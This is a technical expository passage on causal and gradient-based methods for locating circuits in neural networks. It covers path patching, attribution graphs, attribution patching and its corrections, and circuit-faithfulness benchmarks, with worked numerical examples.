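Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. They started with the three heads that copy the right name to the output (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and looked for earlier heads that affect their queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the researchers patched the paths from all four at once, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So in an ordinary run, these four heads steer attention away from the repeated name. The researchers named them S-Inhibition heads, with S for "subject".

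The S-Inhibition heads place about half of their attention on the second "John". Four heads affect the values they read there, and all four respond to the repetition of the name. Two of them attend directly to the first "John", and the other two attend to the word after it. The first two also seem to affect the S-Inhibition heads' keys, but with the opposite sign. Replacing one of these two heads outright would combine both effects, which would partly cancel.

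Path patching shows which connections matter but not what information they carry. To find out, the researchers replaced the S-Inhibition heads' whole outputs with outputs from specially built prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when only the information about where the repeated name first occurred was wrong, and to 1.77 when only the information about the name's identity was switched to the other name. So the copying heads rely more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

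### When one component needs two values

Pearl and his colleagues had defined effects along chosen paths well before this. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) start from a chosen set of edges in a causal graph. Each variable then receives changed values along the chosen edges and its ordinary values along all the others:

$$\tilde v_i = f_i\big(\tilde v_{\text{chosen inputs}},\; v_{\text{other inputs}}\big)$$

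A tilde marks a changed value, and the path-specific effect is $\tilde y - y$. To measure the effect along the path from $A$ through $B$ and $C$ in the example, we set $A$ to 1 for $B$ only, which makes $\tilde B = 2$. $C$ receives the changed $B$ and the ordinary $A$, so $\tilde C = 2 + 2 = 4$. The output receives the ordinary $A$ and $B$ and the changed $C$, so $\tilde Y = 2 + 4 + 4 = 10$ and the effect is $10 - 12 = -2$.

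In this calculation $B$ is 2 when $C$ reads it but 4 when the output does. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness* because it takes different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story. This is a serious problem in medicine, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. They then have to use the pneumonia patients would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the pneumonia the same patients would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use.

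More data doesn't help, because different models can produce the same experimental results. If two-thirds of patients have a symptom without a treatment and one-third have it with the treatment, the treatment might cure one-third of the patients and leave everyone else unchanged. Or it might reverse the symptom in everybody, curing two-thirds and causing it in the rest. Avin and colleagues built two models that differ in this way and give identical results in every possible experiment, yet a path-specific outcome has probability 0 in one and 1/6 in the other. They proved that when there is a recanting witness, the effect can never be determined from experiments without further assumptions about the model, such as linearity. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a rival account of mediation that avoids comparing the same person across conditions, and proves that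 it stays closely tied to the usual account except where there is a recanting witness.

In a neural network, the experimenter can simply compute $B$ twice, once from each value of $A$, and pass each result to the component that needs it. Path patching already does this. When $B$ was an MLP, it was 2 in run 3, where $C$ read it, and 4 in run 4, where the output did. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the idea to any set of paths in any network. They copy every shared node until each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream, this gives

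$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only $x_3$ sends the change through both layers and nowhere else.

Copying makes it possible to compute the effect, but the result can still be hard to interpret because $C$ receives 2 from $B$ while the output receives 4, which never happens in an ordinary run.

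### Too many paths to test

Each layer that adds to the stream doubles the number of paths, because a path can go through it or around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million paths. If we treat the heads separately, a path has 13 options at each attention block and 2 at each MLP, so there are $26^{12}$ paths, or roughly $10^{17}$. This count doesn't distinguish between token positions, or between a head's queries, keys and values.

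Nobody can test all of these one at a time. Some researchers score single edges instead, often with gradients. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis about many paths at once. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds a counterfactual input to all the others, and measures how far the output moves:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed paths intact}}{\text{average change with no paths intact}}$$

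They applied this to *induction heads*, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan" as the next token. According to the standard account, an earlier head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N", and the induction head uses this record to find and copy "athan". They studied two such heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. With the change in the model's loss as the output, the paths in the standard account explained only 28.2% of what these heads do.

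The researchers then added paths in three steps. Letting the induction heads also read what the first-layer heads copy from their own position raised the figure to 48.6%. Letting them match a longer stretch of preceding text raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also copies words that tend to recur, such as names, regardless of what came just before them, and adding the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%. So the standard account is partly right, but it leaves out most of what these two heads do on ordinary text.

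A high percentage shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the other paths may also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide an output by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of them explains the output completely, even though the remaining components do the same work.

### Neurons that act through attention heads

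Sometimes it is enough to study paths of one length, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) did in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP is an OpenAI model that converts images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". Its image transformer divides each image into patches and takes its output from one extra position, the class token.

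The direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are nearly the same for every image. A constant contribution can't help the model tell a dog from a ship. But a neuron can also write to the stream at an image patch, from which a later attention head moves the information to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues call the sum of these contributions the neuron's *second-order effect*:

$$\sum_h \sum_i \big(p_i\, a_i^h\big)\,\big(P\,W^h w\big)$$

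Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $w$ is its fixed output vector, $a_i^h$ is the weight that a later head $h$ gives to that position, $W^h$ is the head's matrix, and $P$ maps the result into the shared space. Only the first bracket depends on the image. If the activation is 2 at some patch and the head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the output gains 0.6 times the vector in the second bracket. The formula leaves out paths through later MLPs and any influence the neuron has on where the heads attend.

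To measure the size of neurons' second-order effects, the researchers replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer at once with their averages, then tested how well a 12-layer version of CLIP classified images. The effects in layers 8–10 mattered most. Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images, and replacing it with its average on the other images barely changed the accuracy.

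They also compared this with ordinary mean ablation of the neurons in layer 9, where all later components can respond:

| Mean ablation of layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| The neurons' activations | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing only the neurons' second-order effects did more damage than removing all of the neurons' variation. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, which is plausible because nothing in the network can respond when an experimenter removes only the second-order effects. But other paths might also oppose the second-order effects in an ordinary run, and this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

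The last column gives the share of the variation in a neuron's effect that lies along a single direction. This share is much higher for second-order effects, so one vector can summarise each neuron fairly well. Because that vector is in the same space as CLIP's captions, the researchers could describe it in words. One neuron's description includes "snowy" and "frost", while others combine unrelated things, such as ships and cars.

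### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic map such connections across an entire language model. Their graphs connect *features* instead of neurons or heads. A feature is a learned unit that ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". The features come from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

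When the researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, and the connections between its features are linear. The error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what produces them.

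The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ sums every linear route from $s$ to $t$ that doesn't pass through another feature. Such a route may go through several attention heads. The incoming edges of $t$ add up to its input. If the input exceeds a threshold, $t$ passes it on, and otherwise $t$ is zero. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and incoming edges of 3, 1.5 and −0.5, so that its input and its activation are both 4. Removing the first source lowers the input by exactly 3, as the edge indicates, but lowers the activation by 4, because the remaining input of 1 is below the threshold.

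So an edge is a direct effect, but it differs from the other direct effects described so far in what it holds fixed:

| Method | Attention heads | MLPs | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect with all other components fixed | outputs frozen | outputs frozen | usually frozen |
| Path patching on the name task | outputs of other heads frozen | recomputed | recomputed |
| Second-order effects in CLIP | weights frozen, outputs carry the change | left out | left out of the basic formula |
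| Attribution graphs | weights frozen, outputs carry the change | replaced by features | frozen |

With the attention weights frozen, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the heads moved it. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph can't represent. This would be a major omission for the name task, because the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the copying heads attend.

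### Testing the graphs by intervention

A graph describes the imitation, and the original model might compute the same output differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether downstream features responded as the graph predicted. They usually flipped the sign of a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero. Within a chosen range of layers, they held the MLP outputs fixed except for the intervention itself, so that its side effects could not build up there.

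In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot model, added 36 and 59. The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the features on the last-digit path weakened, while those on the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

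In another test, the model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the features on the other path, which supports the idea that the two paths are parallel.

Ameisen and colleagues say the results generally match the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. These tests provide good evidence that many of the edges reflect something in the original model. They are less useful for finding what the graphs miss, because the interventions, like the graphs, kept the attention weights frozen. In the acronym test, the researchers also chose the layer range separately for each group of features to maximise its effect on the answer, so the measured effects are a poor guide to how strong the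 connections normally are.

Other researchers can now build these graphs themselves. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects for openly available models and lets users check them by setting features to new values. Anthropic's announcement of the release, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. The website Neuronpedia hosts the graphs and presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

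### A linear graph that includes attention scores

A more recent method, introduced in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), does trace what determines the attention weights, without using a transcoder or a counterfactual prompt. It treats heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation. Each computes scores, turns them into selection weights, and outputs a weighted sum of values. The weights apply to token positions in a head and to neurons in an MLP. The method fixes these weights and the normalisation factor at their values from one ordinary run. Each score is a sum of contributions from the earlier components that wrote to the stream, so the method can divide credit for the score among them.

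To measure how strongly component $k$ affects where a later head $m$ attends, Chen and colleagues take the component's share of the attention score at every position $s$ and calculate the standard deviation of these shares:

$$\text{score}_{k \to m} = \text{std}_s\,\langle X_q,\, c_{k,s}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the match between the head's query at position $q$ and the part of the key that comes from $k$. The interaction score uses the spread because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output. A component that adds 2 to each of three positions' attention scores gets an interaction score of 0, while one that adds 4, 1 and 1 gets about 1.41. For an MLP, the interaction score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

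The researchers compared these scores with 156 knockouts in the language model Pythia-6.9B. In each knockout, they subtracted one component's output from the input to either later attention blocks or later MLPs, but otherwise left it in the stream. They measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text as a result. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and this drop in prediction quality was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

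These correlations are strong, but they concern the sum of a component's scores over all later heads or MLPs, not individual connections. The researchers also picked five components in each layer that were spread across the range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling.

Chen and colleagues used the name task to test individual connections. For each group of heads in the circuit, they ranked the earlier heads that feed it, across 100 prompts. The S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the sources of the copying heads' queries, but only 10 among the sources of their keys, which matches what path patching had found. The other links they checked had median ranks of 1 to 3.

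However, the researchers left the first-layer heads out of these rankings, and including them makes some of the ranks worse. First-layer components get a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. To confirm this, Chen and colleagues switched to prompts with three unrelated names. In layers 2–6, components from the known circuit appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components hardly changed. These first-layer components seem to supply a constant background that later heads use for any text. The method still needs a matched counterfactual prompt to separate this background from task-specific work, because a single run can't do so. The researchers had no such prompt for a second task, in which the model must produce a number greater than a given one, so they could not make the distinction there.

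## Estimating many effects from gradients

Patching each component takes one extra run of the network. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count every neuron at every token position as a separate component. By that count, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so measuring each one's effect exactly would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

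*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute, estimates all of these effects from one gradient. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes this rate for every activation in a single backward pass. Multiplying it by the change in the activation gives the estimate:

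$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

$a$ is the component's value on the clean prompt, $a'$ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and $M$ is the output metric, such as the logit difference. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

The estimate approximates the total effect, because the gradient passes back through every later layer that responds to the component. To approximate the direct effect instead, the experimenter must freeze the later components by blocking the gradient from passing through them. If the experimenter also freezes the normalisation factor, the estimate is exact and matches direct logit attribution, except that it compares the component's output with its counterfactual value instead of zero.

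The estimate is wrong, for example, when the output is $a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2. The true change is 4 − 1 = 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. This is too low because the slope rises as $a$ increases, and the estimate uses only the slope at the start. Moving $a$ from 2 back to 1 gives an estimate of −4 for a true change of −3, so the size of the estimate also depends on which prompt the gradient comes from.

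Nanda expected attribution patching to do worse on large components, such as whole layers, because larger changes are more likely to have nonlinear effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a median error of 5.4% for attention heads and 45.6% for the outputs of whole MLPs. The larger error is tolerable for whole MLPs in a small model, since a researcher can patch each of them exactly instead.

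### Scoring the connections between components

The same gradients can score edges, meaning connections from one component to another. In *edge attribution patching*, the score of the edge from a sender $s$ to a receiver $r$ is

$$\text{score}_{s \to r} = (a_s' - a_s)\cdot \nabla_{\text{in}_r} M$$

where $\text{in}_r$ is the vector that $r$ reads from the residual stream. The sender adds its output to that vector, so the change in the output is also the change in what the receiver reads. The score estimates what would happen if the change went straight from $s$ to $r$ and then onward through everything after $r$. This is path patching with one sender and one receiver, and with everything between them frozen, including the MLPs.

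Suppose a head's output is a single number that changes by 2. The gradient is 0.5 at the input of one later head, −0.2 at the input of another, and 0.3 along the direct route to the logits. Multiplying each gradient by 2 gives the three edges' scores, which are 1, −0.4 and 0.6. They add up to 1.2, the head's own attribution-patching score, because the gradient at the head's output is the sum of the gradients along its outgoing edges. Exact path effects generally don't add up like this.

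On a single GPU, Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

### Saturated attention and cancelled gradients

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by the size of their estimated effects, then patch the top ones exactly. A component with an inflated estimate is ruled out after one wasted run, but an important component whose estimate is near zero is never patched. They therefore looked for these false negatives and found two common causes.

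The first is saturated attention. If only one key changes, a head's attention weight on that position is a sigmoid function of the attention score, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose that a head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other word, and that its output is 3 times the weight on "Mary". On the clean prompt, the score for "Mary" is 5 higher than the other word's, so the weight is 0.993. Patching the key for "Mary" makes its score 1 lower than the other word's, so the weight falls to 0.269 and the output changes by −2.17. But the slope of the sigmoid at 5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 0.0066 × (−6), or about −0.12, which makes the key appear to have almost no effect on the output.

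Kramár and colleagues repair this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = (w' - w)\cdot \nabla_w M$$

where $w$ holds the clean attention weights and $w'$ the weights after patching the query or key. In the example, this gives 3 × (0.269 − 0.993) = −2.17, which is exact because the rest of the example is linear. For all the queries and keys together, the extra computation costs less than two forward runs of the model.

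The second cause is cancellation. If a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in one of them can cause a large relative error in the estimated total. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

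The repair, called GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to freezing that layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$, since the estimate is always zero when the dropped layer is the component's own.

In a 12-layer model, suppose that the indirect effect of −1.8 runs entirely through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 2, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02. The GradDrop score is (2 + 0 + 0.2) / 11 = 0.2. It matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, and GradDrop would also give a high score to a component whose effects really do cancel. But a filter only needs to avoid missing the component, since exact patching can then check the components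 that score high.

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the repaired attention estimates removed many false negatives among queries and keys. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated, but it helped less when averaging over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair of prompts is usually detected on others. The researchers also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that effects of opposite sign on different prompts don't cancel.

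These repairs don't guarantee that every large effect is found, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the components that weren't ranked near the top. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching subsets that include it with the average effect of patching subsets that don't. They use these differences to estimate, at a chosen confidence level, how large a missed effect could be. The check assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

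### Integrating the gradient along the patch

A more general remedy is to take the gradient at several points between the two values, an approach called *integrated gradients*. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use this form, where $m$ is the number of steps:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_a M(a_i)$$

The points $a_i$ lie on the straight line between $a$ and $a'$. For the output $a^2$, the gradients at 1 and 1.5 average 2.5, which is closer to the true change of 3 than the original estimate of 2. Ten evenly spaced points starting at 1 give 2.9. If only this component varies and the output changes smoothly, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the steps get smaller.

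Integrated gradients began as a method for scoring a model's inputs. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended it to hidden units under the name *conductance*. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and follow what the hidden unit $a$ does along the way:

$$\text{conductance}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{dt}\,dt$$

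Conductance differs from the effect of patching one unit because it is measured while all the other units change too. If the output is $a \cdot b$ and both units rise from 0 to 1 together, each has a conductance of 0.5. Patching only one of them from 0 to 1 would leave the output at 0, because the other unit would still be 0.

Researchers who use integrated gradients on components face the same choice between moving each component separately and moving them all together. Moving each head separately approximates its own effect, but with ten steps it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Moving all components together takes only ten backward passes per prompt, but each score then combines a component's own effect and its interactions with other components.

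### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Two other methods keep the single backward pass but change what it computes. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradients with coefficients from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. One common coefficient for an activation function is its output divided by its input. This ratio is usually nonzero even where the function is flat and its gradient is zero, so RelP can still attribute some effect to a component that feeds into a saturated unit.

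GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient through the attention softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the score of one shifts attention to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, so the gradient for each score is zero even though the head needs at least one of the positions. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this shift, so both positions get credit.

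However, exact patching includes the shift, because the head recomputes its attention weights when one score changes. A method that leaves out the shift should therefore predict the exact effects of single patches less well in such cases. This may be why GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang looked at the five heads with the largest effects. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the error was 54.71% with GIM and 18.07% without it. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M that didn't single out the largest effects, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM is meant to find good circuits, which is a different goal from predicting the effect of each patch.

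### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$ for the change and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to $a$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

For the output $a^2$, the second derivative is 2 and the change is 1, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. The corrected estimate is 2 + 1 = 3, which is exact because $a^2$ has no terms above second order.

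For a component with hundreds of entries, $H$ would be a large matrix, but the correction only needs the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. A program can compute it by taking the gradient, computing its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating the result. The correction therefore needs a second backward pass and in practice takes nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching.

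The size of the correction relative to the original estimate gives a *reliability score*:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, the score is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, so the correction is half as large as the estimate. A higher score means a less reliable estimate, despite the score's name. When the score is about 1, the missing curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

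On the name task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of all heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, a clear sign of an unreliable estimate. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which ranked the head 12th but was still only about half of the true effect.

A large patch can also make the correction overshoot. For example, if the output is $1 - e^{-a}$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 3, the true change is 0.95. The gradient estimate is 3 and the correction is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true change than the original estimate. To address this, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each. With five steps, the estimate in this example is 0.88.

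They tested both versions on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The error here is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
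| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

On the name task, five steps removed about 82% of the error in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for the expansion to be accurate. Five steps brought the error only slightly below its starting level.

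The remaining errors in the lower rows are strange. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M the error rose from 17.26% with ten steps to 18.47% with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the gradients and the exact measurements were for slightly different interventions, which more steps would not fix.

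### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang's main claim is that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from curvature at the patched unit. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network with that of the neuron's activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

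This comparison isn't quite fair to the local explanation. If $z$ is the input to a neuron and $a = f(z)$ is its activation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(a)\, f'(z)^2 + M'(a)\, f''(z)$$

The neuron's own curvature contributes $M'(a) f''(z)$, but Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves out $M'(a)$, which measures how strongly the output depends on the neuron. We should therefore expect the correction to fail whether or not local curvature matters.

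Their other results suggest that approximating a neuron's own activation function adds a good deal of error. Replacing $z$ and replacing $a$ are the same intervention, with the same true effect, but in Pythia-2.8B the median error was 35.4% when they took the gradient at $z$ and 6.2% when they took it at $a$. The only difference is that the estimate at $z$ has to approximate the activation function. Most of the error at $z$ therefore seems to come from this approximation, and a researcher can avoid it by working with $a$, as Kramár and colleagues did for this reason.

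The claim is true of attention heads almost by definition. A head's output enters the residual stream linearly, so only later components can make its effect nonlinear.

Anyone who has computed the reliability score for every component can correct every estimate with no extra computation, because the score already contains the correction. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with high scores, but the score is more useful for deciding where to take several steps or patch exactly. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

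One way to make the correction practical in large models is to compute a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and read each component's correction off the result. Because every component changes in that product, each correction also includes cross-terms with the other components, which are absent from the exact effect of patching one component alone.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

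Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this with Guided-AP, which relies on attribution patching's tendency to err in the same direction for many components on any one prompt.

For a single prompt, the method sorts a layer's neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates and measures a small sample from each group exactly by patching. It then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate and uses the rest of the budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.9, every unmeasured estimate goes up by 0.03. The mean would be 0.21 because of one unusual neuron, and using the mean always did worse than using the median in the paper's tests.

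With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, and shifting the other neurons' estimates by that amount, increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task.

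These gains are in accuracy over all neurons. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction adds little for someone who wants only a shortlist.

The second version of Guided-AP corrects for errors that recur across prompts. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect by about 0.1 on several prompts, it probably does so on similar prompts too, so the researchers can add 0.1 to the head's average without measuring it again. On factual questions, this reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the name task, it raised the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, since they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors may be different on other prompts. Learning the errors also takes extra computation, so the method only saves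 computation overall in studies with at least 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### From accurate scores to faithful circuits

These corrections aim to predict the effect of patching one component, but many researchers use the scores to choose a circuit. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores for single components don't imply a faithful circuit. Two components may each look unimportant because either can compensate when the other is patched, but a circuit that leaves out both will fail.

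The MIB benchmark tests circuits directly. Mueller and colleagues use the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A method ranks the components or edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. For each one, it replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values and computes the faithfulness $f$, the normalised score described earlier. With $k$ for the fraction of the network in the circuit, the benchmark then computes two summaries:

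$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD (circuit-model distance) means its circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose two methods each score 0 with an empty circuit and 1 with the full network, but with half of the network the first scores 1.5 and the second scores 1. Joining the points with straight lines, as the benchmark does, gives the first method a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.5, and the second a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. The first method does better on CPR because its half-size circuit leaves out components that hurt the answer.

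Zhang and Wang's own results show that accuracy and faithfulness can come apart. These are for the name task in Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Error for single heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 16.53% | 1.28 | 0.0445 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.63% | 3.29 | 0.0541 |
| Five corrected steps | 6.58% | 2.15 | 0.0544 |

In one of the six settings tested, the method that was least accurate for single heads produced the circuits closest to the model. The comparison is imperfect, because the circuits consist of edges rather than single heads, and the version of integrated gradients used for them moves everything at once. In the other five settings, the five-step correction beat both alternatives on both measures, so better estimates usually did help.

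Arora and colleagues skip the estimates and train the ranking itself. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, gives every component a score $s$, starting at zero. At each training step it draws a random circuit size $k$ and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}(s + c_k)$$

The constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$. Each component then outputs a mixture of its own value, with weight $\alpha$, and its value on the counterfactual prompt, with weight $1 - \alpha$. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the mixed network favours the right answer as strongly as possible. Because the circuit size varies during training, this produces one ranking for circuits of every size, whereas earlier methods of this kind had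 to train a separate mask for each size.

Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step gives the same ranking as attribution patching on the partly mixed network, and that averaging this step over all sizes gives a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores depend on which other components are in the circuit.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method ranked first on the official MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the secret test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat exact patching of single components in their own tests. Exact patching has no approximation error, so this is good evidence that even perfect scores for single components don't give the best circuits.

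However, the training objective is almost the same as CPR. Both reward a large logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes with equal weight. The method wasn't trained on the secret test examples, but the competing methods weren't trained to maximise the benchmark's measure. An average of 5.6 also means that the selected circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that support an answer, but they describe the model's normal behaviour poorly.

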